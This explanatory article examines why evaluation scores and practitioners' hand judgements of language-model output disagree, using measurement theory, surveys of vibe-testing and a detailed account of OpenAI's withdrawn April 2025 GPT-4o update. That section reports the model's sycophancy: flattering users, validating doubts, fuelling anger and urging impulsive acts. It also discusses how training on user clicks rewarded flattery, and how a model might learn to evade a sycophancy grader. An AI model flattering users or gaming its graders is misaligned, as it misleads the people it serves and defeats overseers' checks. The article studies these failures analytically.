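# When evaluation scores and practitioners' judgement of AI output disagree

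## What scores and impressions measure, and why they can disagree

People who build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, judge a model's output in two ways. They compute scores, which are numbers that a fixed procedure produces from the outputs, such as a test pass rate, a rating from an automated grader, or the rate at which users click on a suggestion. They also read the outputs and form an impression, a qualitative judgement by someone who knows the task. When practitioners do this informally, trying out a new model by hand for an hour or so, they call it a vibe check. Scores and impressions often agree. When they don't, a team needs to know what each one measures to decide which to act on.

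Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about its payroll software. The team tests it on 400 stored questions, and a second language model marks each answer as a pass or a fail. The current version passes on 82% of the questions and a new version on 87%. Before the release, the team's best reviewer, who spent six years on the support desk, reads thirty conversations between the new version and trial customers. She objects to ten of them, up from six when she did the same with the old version. She concludes that the new version is worse and, when asked why, says its answers feel evasive.

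The run over the 400 questions is an offline evaluation, a test done on a stored set of inputs before release. The second model is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or compare another model's outputs. It uses a rubric, a written set of criteria with scoring instructions. Each criterion is one requirement, for example that the answer names the right menu. The team could also get a score from real users' behaviour by running an A/B test, in which it divides live users at random between the two versions and compares, say, how many come back with the same question.

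### From a construct to a score

None of these procedures measures helpfulness directly. Helpfulness is a construct, meaning the quality the team wants to measure rather than any procedure for measuring it. Political scientists have long had the same difficulty with democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001) described four levels, from an idea to a number, in *Measurement Validity*. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to generative AI in *Position*.

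The top level is the background concept, the full range of things people mean by a word such as "helpful". Systematization narrows it to an explicit definition with observable signs. For the payroll assistant, the definition might be that a customer could finish the task from the answer alone, and one sign might be that the answer gives the steps in a workable order. Operationalization turns the definition into a measuring procedure, here the rubric, the judge's instructions and the rule that converts marks on individual criteria into a pass or a fail. Applying the procedure to actual outputs produces the scores, which are the fourth level. Wallach and colleagues add a step in the reverse direction, called interrogation, which checks whether the scores support the meaning people give them.

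Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups and a set of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, then count how often each pattern occurs. A member of one of the groups might object to the definition because the list has no entry for calling disabled people "inspirational". An auditor who finds a bug that drops one of the counts from the total is objecting to the procedure instead, and settling that takes different people. Adcock and Collier insist on separating the two kinds of objection. They argue that nobody can say whether a democracy score of 5 out of 10 fits Mexico before 2000 until the person asking specifies a definition of democracy.

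AI evaluations often go straight from the background concept to the procedure. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. Neither defined stereotyping explicitly enough for its crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write that current evaluations skip systematization, the step of defining the concept explicitly, more often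 than any other step, largely because it takes so much work.

The skipped step matters because one concept can be measured in several ways. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) observe in *Results-Actionability Gap* that helpfulness might be measured as a task completion rate, a satisfaction score or a quality rating. A customer who completes a payroll run but finds the assistant irritating raises the completion rate and lowers the satisfaction score.

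A score also depends on which outputs someone chose to measure. Social scientists often receive their data ready-made, so the four-level scheme traditionally leaves sampling out, but a team evaluating a language model usually has to pick the inputs itself. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers. In 12.3% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, the items came only from readily available datasets.

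### An impression is also a measurement

The reviewer reached her verdict of "worse" through the same measurement steps. Adcock and Collier wrote their framework for both qualitative and quantitative research. Van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products, count expert judgement as a measurement but not as a metric, because it yields no number. The reviewer's instrument is her own reading, her construct is whatever she means by "evasive" and its opposite, and her sample is thirty conversations.

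Her measurement differs from the judge's in that she has stated neither the construct nor the sample. She may be unable to state the construct because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, people can grasp a concept intuitively without being able to articulate it. The construct may also shift as she reads, because grading outputs tends to change the grader's criteria. Nobody recorded how she got those thirty conversations. She may have taken the latest ones, or the ones that customers had complained about.

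She may still be right. A rubric can easily omit something that everyone on a support desk knows, and a reader who reacts to the whole answer has a decent chance of noticing it. But her verdict is hard to confirm or dispute because her colleagues have no definition to inspect.

Measurement theorists speak of convergent validity when two instruments for the same concept give similar results. Wallach and colleagues point out that if both instruments rest on the same explicit definition, a discrepancy suggests a fault in one of the procedures. If the definitions differ, the discrepancy could come from the definitions, the procedures or both. When a team compares a rubric with an unwritten standard, the definitions nearly always differ, so it is premature to ask which of the two is right.

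### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a procedure measures the construct it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise* with an exercise in which a person tries to time five laps of exactly ten seconds on a phone's stopwatch without looking at the screen. The variation between laps is noise. The laps may also be too short or too long on average, which is bias. Noise makes a measure unreliable, while bias makes it invalid even if its results are consistent. Some methodologists hold that a very noisy measure can't be valid either, while others accept it as valid if it is right on average. Separating noise from bias helps in diagnosing a disagreement because the remedies differ. Averaging more readings reduces noise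 but doesn't change bias.

An LLM judge can be consistent without measuring what it is supposed to measure. For example, a judge that passed everything would be perfectly consistent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence. Some edits to the claims altered only the wording or register, so the correct verdict stayed the same. Others changed the correct verdict with a small alteration, such as turning "may improve" in one river basin into "improves" in all of them. Human annotators established the direction of the change. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The test covers a narrow construct, and the figures may not carry over to payroll questions.

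### How much agreement to expect

The obvious way to check reliability between two raters is to count how often they agree. The trouble is that raters who pass nearly everything agree nearly always. Suppose two reviewers mark the same 100 outputs, each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 90. If they had handed out their marks at random at those rates, both would pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure for two raters, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

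κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The kappa of 0.44 is a fairer description than the 90% agreement because each reviewer fails ten outputs, and they have only five of those in common. If each had passed half the outputs, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa suits two fixed raters who sort every item into categories. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement in a similar way, but also handles larger or changing groups of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. Many evaluations report neither. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure of any kind. Caban selected the papers to cover known failure modes, so the share across the field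 may differ.

Unreliability also limits how closely a score and an impression can track each other across outputs. Spearman's attenuation formula, in the form that *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

*Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* notes that two instruments measuring the same construct should have a true correlation of 1. So if the score has a reliability of 0.81 and the reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.64, their expected correlation is at most √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. If both measures are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that noise alone makes them rank about one pair of outputs in four in opposite orders.

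Single human raters often have a reliability below 0.64. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of individual ratings of model output was between 0.492 and 0.545, and became acceptable only when ratings were averaged across raters. If a rater's reliability is 0.5 and a score's is 0.81, the ceiling on their correlation drops to about 0.64. Some researchers now report such a ceiling next to their results. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the square root of the reliability of the averaged human ratings as roughly the best correlation any model could reach, which is the attenuation formula with the model's reliability set to 1. This practice should be more common. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports only low to moderate correlations between LLM judges and human judgement,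 and without the ceiling nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to the judges.

The 0.72 limit assumes that the two measures' random errors are independent. If something throws both off in the same direction, the observed correlation can exceed that limit. The limit also depends on reliability figures, which vary with the outputs used to estimate them. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. One common reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 for the most uniform answers to 0.68 for the most varied. Two versions of the same assistant tend to produce similar answers, so a reliability estimated on a more varied set will probably make the limit look too high.

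### Five explanations of a disagreement

A score and an impression can conflict because of random noise, because they are based on different inputs or measure different qualities, or because the score is invalid or the impression is biased. More than one of these causes may apply at once.

Random noise is the easiest explanation to check. If the two payroll versions were equally good and each set of answers were an independent sample, a gap of at least five points on 400 questions would occur about 6% of the time, and a gap of at least four objections in thirty conversations about 30% of the time. On these numbers, the reviewer's finding is much weaker evidence than the score gap, however experienced she is. Teams and researchers often skip this calculation. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

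The score and the reviewer may both be right, but about different inputs. The stored questions may be single, tidy sentences, while the trial customers changed their minds halfway through and left out the year. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that evaluation prompts are often shorter and cleaner than real queries, and that a model which does well on them may do much worse in production. It adds that human evaluators are not a random sample of users, so the reviewer's inputs can be unrepresentative too. An expert may test a model with questions that interest her but that no customer asks.

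A score and a reviewer can disagree about the same answers when they are based on different constructs. The rubric might reward an answer for covering every relevant rule, while the reviewer might care whether a flustered office manager could act on it. An answer that lists six exceptions before its main point passes the rubric but fails the reviewer's standard. More data won't settle this, because the team has to decide which quality it wants or whether to track both.

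A score is invalid when the rubric has the right criteria but the score doesn't reflect whether the output meets them. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The model credited answers with points they didn't contain 10.4% of the time and missed points they did contain 0.1% of the time. Errors this lopsided don't cancel out over 400 questions. Caban cites a study with a cruder failure, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in a benchmark.

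A score can start out valid and lose its validity because people use it as a target. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997, which FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry, quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

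- Regressional: whoever picks the highest score also picks luck. If a score has a reliability of 0.64 across a set of candidate prompts, the winner's real lead over the average will be, in expectation, about 64% of its measured lead.
- Extremal: optimization pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers may have been better up to 200 words and tiresome at 800.
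- Causal: a change acts on the score without acting on the quality. The payroll team might tell its assistant to mention every item in the rubric.
- Adversarial: someone else has reasons of their own to raise the number, for instance a vendor who knows what the buyer's test contains.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how its errors are distributed. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a proxy stays useful as long as extreme values of true quality are more common than extreme errors. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

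The remaining possibility is that the impression is biased. The payroll reviewer knew which version she was reading, and after a year with the old one, its output may look right to her only because she is used to it. Surface features can also sway a reader. Chen and colleagues used surface form alone to predict how people voted between pairs of chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a public test. They predicted 67.4% of the votes correctly, where guessing would get about half. Many votes that look like judgements of quality can therefore be predicted without considering what the answers claim, though this doesn't prove that style misled the voters, since a well-organized answer may also be a better one. If an LLM judge favours the same surface features, it will agree with the human readers, and no disagreement will alert the team to the problem.

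## How practitioners judge outputs by hand

People who test models by hand, or "vibe-test" them, mostly use their own tasks and have no fixed set of prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through X, Reddit and similar sites, 82% of whom had vibe-tested a model. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work (73%) and comparing outputs from different models (65%). About half improvised their prompts each time, and only 10% had a consistent set.

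Of those who answered the question, 86% had at some point found a model significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. A single such experience was enough for a yes, so this is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it sounds. Half chose 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked how closely people's impressions generally match published results. The sample is also small and self-selected. People who volunteer for a survey about vibe-testing probably do more of it than most, and 47% of these respondents called themselves AI experts.

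The respondents thought benchmarks were worst at measuring how well a model fits their own workflow (61%) and its style or tone (41%). Still, 92% named correctness among the things that matter most when they judge a response.

### Testers choose both the questions and the standard

Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models to see how people test them: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts or news articles. They had language models extract each passage in which someone tried a model on a specific task and gave a qualitative judgement, then checked the extracts by hand. They chose sources that were concrete and varied, so the collection shows what testers do but not how often they do it.

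Testers adapted both what they asked and how they judged the answer. They varied the type of task, its complexity, its real-world setting, the role or audience they specified, how much they left unsaid, how tight the constraints were, and whether they supplied reference material. They judged outputs on correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with their workflow, how hard the model was to steer, how it handled ambiguity, consistency across runs, trustworthiness, and how human it felt. They also varied how they set up the comparison, for example by viewing outputs side by side.

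A benchmark applies the same inputs and criteria to every model, whoever runs it. Two careful vibe-testers may use different inputs and criteria, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models without either having made a mistake.

### Simulating a tester

Itzhak and colleagues then built a pipeline that imitates this behaviour to test whether it changes which model ranks higher. The pipeline uses 100 short Python exercises from each of two public benchmarks.

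1. Someone describes a user in a sentence or two, and a language model can turn this into a profile of input and output preferences. For the main experiment, the researchers wrote four profiles themselves: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile gives every output quality a weight from 1 to 5.
2. A language model proposes changes to the exercise that suit the profile and rewrites the prompt accordingly. A further check asks whether the goal and the correct solution are still the same.
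3. Two models answer the prompt, and the benchmark's own tests check their code.
4. LLM judges compare the two answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, such as clarity and workflow fit. They see each pair twice, with the order swapped.
5. If only one answer passes the tests, it wins. Otherwise the weighted judgements decide.

One exercise is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version also calls for code that runs in a notebook, a plain explanation before each block, and some small experiments to try afterwards. The advanced developer's version calls for the final code and a very brief note on how it works and the computing resources it needs.

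The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 (OpenAI, late 2025) won against GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, and against the older GPT-4o. The control prompts are neutral rewordings that add nothing about the user.

| Opponent and prompt | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, control | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
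| GPT-OSS-20B, personalized | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, control | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, personalized | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

In the rows for the original prompts, every simulated user gets the same exercises, so the differences between users come from their criteria. GPT-5.1 loses nearly every comparison with GPT-OSS-20B when the judge takes the beginner's view, but wins nearly every one when it takes the advanced developer's. Differences in correctness hardly affect these results, because both models solved more than nine in ten of the problems.

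Personalizing the prompts then reverses the beginner's preference. Itzhak and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution by default, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. On a bare benchmark prompt, the model whose default style suits the reader therefore has an advantage. A real beginner would probably ask for an explanation, and GPT-5.1 can supply one. Results for the control prompts stay within seven points of those for the originals, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change. Length doesn't explain it either, since adding just one to three words, as in "Write a simple function", raised the beginner's figure against GPT-OSS-20B from 3% to 16%.

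The effect was not uniform. Gemini 3 Pro went from roughly even with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B to winning at least 90% of comparisons for three of the four users, while two Qwen models of more similar size shifted much less. The choice of rewriter and judges matters too. GPT-5.1 had written the personalized prompts and was one of the three judges in its own matches. When Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 no longer judged, GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner against GPT-OSS-20B rose from 4% to only 40%. That is still a large shift, but it no longer changes the winner. (GPT-OSS-20B, the other contestant, stayed on as a judge.)

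The most serious weakness is the comparison with human judgement. Six graduate students each compared 12 pairs of answers while playing a novice or an advanced developer. On the original prompts, they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time and with each other 94%. On the personalized prompts, the figures were 50% and 40%, no better than chance after correcting for base rates. The LLM judges agreed with each other on all the personalized items, but the researchers had screened the items for agreement between judges. There were only eight personalized comparisons, and the students said they sometimes skimmed the long answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive and accept that the reversals may partly reflect preferences that the LLM judges share.

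So there is some human evidence that the better model depends on the reader's criteria, but none yet that personalizing the prompt changes which model wins. All the users were also simulated. Results for two more profiles, which the researchers based on a Reddit user's posts and a YouTube channel, moved in the same direction on 25 problems, but neither person judged any of the answers. A better test would have real users bring their own tasks and compare the answers blind.

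### From a verdict to a change

Someone choosing a model for personal use can stop once they have a preference. A product team also has to work out what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed their 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, in fields including healthcare, law and education. They identified ten evaluation practices:

- Running evaluations: vibe checks (12 of the 19 described them), user feedback (17), continuing work with domain experts (15) and automated tests (13).
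- Designing evaluations: extracting criteria from reactions and feedback (14), choosing metrics (14) and turning ad hoc methods into reusable tools (11).
- Organizational work: getting colleagues to agree on what they are evaluating (13), documenting methods (6) and arguing for evaluation to get time and money (10).

Vibe checks ranged from a gut feeling to a nearly formal procedure. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like that character, and entered scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Another practitioner first prompted the model informally to decide what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses under different settings for users to rate. Expert testers at OpenAI also try out models by hand before a release.

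A team's impressions can differ from its users'. One interviewee described sessions in which people thought aloud while using a voice assistant. The engineers saw the assistant do something only roughly related to the request and called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One cause is that feedback often describes the whole response. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronizing. The team took this seriously, but they couldn't tell from her remark whether to change the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. The payroll reviewer's colleagues likewise can't tell what to change from her comment "evasive".

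The other cause is that many parts of the product can produce the same fault. A poor answer may come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the documents that a search step retrieved, or some combination. Scores are no better than impressions for finding the source. One practitioner asked her colleagues what they would do if a groundedness score, which measures whether answers are supported by the source documents, was 0.5. The best reply was that they would monitor trends. Some teams end up rebuilding the whole product, and others ship with faults they know about.

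Van der Maden and colleagues draw three strategies from the teams that coped better:

- Plan the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how it would notice it, and what it could adjust in response.
- Keep a record of what people notice. Teams turned impressions into testable hypotheses in a shared log, met weekly for half an hour to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an output failed as well as marking it wrong.
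- Change one thing at a time, and note the date, the effect, and whether the change stayed.

This advice is sensible, but it rests on practitioners' accounts of their own work, and nobody has compared teams that follow it with teams that don't. Changing one thing at a time is also known to miss improvements that require two changes together, such as a new prompt that helps only with a new retrieval setting. Reading many failures systematically and sorting them by type would give a team a better idea of where to start.

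### A stage to outgrow or a lasting need

Practitioners relied on reading outputs by hand before ChatGPT existed. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generation systems and surveyed 61, about half of them in academia. In the survey, 77% always or often examined outputs by hand, but only 38% of those always or often followed a formal method. More respondents considered practitioners' own inspection reliable (71%) than considered automatic metrics reliable (50%).

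*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on 26 interviews and 182 survey responses from teams at Microsoft about work on language models. Manual effort was a challenge for 77% of survey respondents, and the researchers describe manual testing as labour-intensive and inefficient. About half had tried LLM judges as a remedy, but interviewees found the judges flaky, so teams had people recheck the verdicts.

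Van der Maden and colleagues argue that hand-reading may be a necessary adaptation to how language models work, and that both studies instead treat it as a problem to solve. They give four reasons. General-purpose models meet needs that no general benchmark covers. Outputs vary from run to run, and users legitimately disagree about what is good. Familiar metrics no longer indicate what to fix. New evaluation frameworks often take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

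They overstate the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues. The remark they cite about an "in-between phase" came from one interviewee, who was talking about automatic metrics. Zhou and colleagues object that people read outputs informally and rarely report how they did it, which is compatible with reading them by hand indefinitely. The four reasons also differ in how long they are likely to last. Better tools could make a framework easier to learn, but they wouldn't make users agree on what is patronizing. The habit has persisted across three studies, but that doesn't prove it is necessary, since the alternatives may have been immature throughout.

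*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 builders of AI agents for software engineering, 15 of them at large technology companies, and a survey of 80 more. Teams increasingly defined their evaluations early and used them to guide development, and one built its own benchmarks for almost every feature. Yet 18 of the 20 interviewees lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. One asked how anyone could define and measure taste, meaning a senior engineer's sense of where to make a change and what a good one looks like.

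Some teams without benchmarks don't depend on reading outputs themselves. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the case-study teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring after release.

The dispute is easier to settle if one separates discovering what matters from deciding whether to release. Hand-reading looks hard to replace for discovery, because a fixed procedure checks only the qualities that someone has already thought of. Teams also need to keep doing it. Lyu and colleagues report that a model provider's update can change an agent's behaviour even when the team has changed nothing, so last quarter's list of qualities may no longer cover what goes wrong. The case for basing a release decision on an unrecorded impression is much weaker, because once a tester can say that "evasive" means an answer that never names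 the menu, a colleague or an LLM judge can check 400 answers for it.

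## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: good metrics and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on the company's measurements, but some of its expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea "has potential".

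Two detailed accounts of the decision differ on how much the testers had said. OpenAI published its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries based their New York Times report on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The evidence before the release

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the April update |
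|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked it |
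| Expert testing | Long hands-on sessions by staff who know how OpenAI wants its models to behave | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. They mostly concerned users with bad intentions, so a model that encouraged an ordinary user in a bad plan could pass them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. The expert testing, which OpenAI calls a vibe check, could not block a launch.

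Engineers had built many versions of the update, and the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests went into the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI then had to choose between these results and what it calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

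The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the favourable numbers were weak evidence

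A good test result supports an update only if a bad update would probably have done worse. The offline evaluations did not meet this condition because none of them tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI had not turned the guidance or the research into a test that an update had to take before release. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

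Steven Adler, who formerly led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Such a test might not have been conclusive, because the version already in use, GG, was also too flattering, and comparing HH with it would have understated the problem.

The A/B test's weakness was that it was not independent of the training. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then counted the same kind of click, which made this final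 check vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the plain answers they rate, and to 84% of the same answers when a compliment comes first. Training on those clicks teaches the model to add the compliment. Its approval in the A/B test then rises by four points, although its advice is no better. The test uses new clicks, so it can reveal that an apparent gain in training was just noise, but it can't detect the bias toward flattery because the users in the test share it.

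A win in the test is therefore much weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If a better update wins 90% of the time and one that is only more flattering wins 80% of the time, a win raises the probability that the update is better from 50% to only 53%.

The A/B test overlapped only partly with the training, since it also recorded side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which OpenAI has not said it trained on. These measures probably had some of the same bias, though, because someone who enjoys a compliment may also prefer the flattering answer in a comparison and return the next day. A short test also reveals little about how people's use of a chatbot changes over time. In its first, briefer account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

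It is uncertain how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI described its diagnosis as early and thought that several changes might have combined, including one to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. It is also unclear whether training on clicks was new. OpenAI's first account describes it as an ordinary part of shaping the model, but Willison (2025), a blogger who follows language models closely, took the fuller account to mean that OpenAI had not used the clicks this way before, which surprised him. If earlier updates did use them, the A/B tests of those updates had the same weakness.

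The A/B test may still have accurately measured what users liked. Many complained about HH as soon as it came out, but GPT-4o in general had devoted users. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports that some of them mourned it when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's mistake was to treat the fact that users liked a model as enough evidence that it was good for them.

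### How much weight the testers deserved

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI drew a similar lesson. Whether that lesson is a good one depends partly on what the testers said.

According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes this to mean that nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing unnamed employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account and OpenAI's could both be accurate if the team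 discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test finding.

If the team named the problem, its colleagues could have checked it quickly by giving HH and GG a few hundred prompts describing bad plans and counting how often each model endorsed the plans. If the testers said only that the model felt off, the people deciding on the launch had much less information to act on.

Nobody has published how often such vague flags prove false. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag four of the five faulty ones and about 28 of the 95 sound ones, so about one in eight flagged updates would be faulty. If they flagged only 5% of the sound updates, nearly half of the flagged updates would be faulty. Even OpenAI may not know its testers' real rates, because it had released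 only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year since the model's launch, too few to estimate those rates from releases alone.

When a flag is right one time in eight, giving testers a veto is worthwhile only if releasing a faulty update does more than seven times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Blocking a sound update does some harm, since users go without its improvements. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the harm from a faulty update could easily be more than seven times as large. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases aren't limited to HH, which was in use for less than a week, so they show how serious the harm can be but not how much of it HH caused.

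OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days, rather than cancelling it, while the testers collected the replies that bothered them and looked for a pattern. A short delay is much less disruptive than a cancellation, so testers' concerns can justify one even if such concerns usually turn out to be wrong.

The testers' warning may have been less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI wrote that they "were hinting at something important" only after it knew what was wrong. Before the release, a remark about tone could have meant that the model was too chatty, or merely unfamiliar. Updates that testers dislike but users enjoy don't get a public postmortem, so the known cases are a skewed sample. There is also no public record of whether the testers objected to GG in March. If they didn't, they missed a fault that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged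 when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica accepts that experts may be better than benchmarks or crowd ratings at detecting subtle changes in behaviour. But she doubts that their judgements of a model's personality are stable, or that they indicate how risky an update is. The April case can't resolve either doubt, the first about the reliability of vibe checks and the second about their validity.

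The case supports a narrower lesson than Willison's, which is that OpenAI should have followed up the testers' unease because the tests behind its favourable numbers could hardly have detected sycophancy. If it had run a good sycophancy test and found nothing, releasing the update despite a vague objection would have been much easier to defend.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions.

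OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports two kinds of tests for sycophancy. In the offline test, models answered a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, OpenAI examined a random sample of replies and found that the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. This was a better use of A/B testing than in April because OpenAI examined what the model wrote as well as how users reacted.

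The independence problem may have returned, however, because OpenAI had also scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. It does not say whether the same grader produced the training and test scores. If so, the model could have learned to avoid flattery that the grader detects, such as gushing praise, while still giving in to users in ways the grader misses. Testing on real traffic supplies new inputs, but the grader would still miss the same kinds of sycophancy. A more independent check would be to have people who didn't help design the reward read a sample of the replies.

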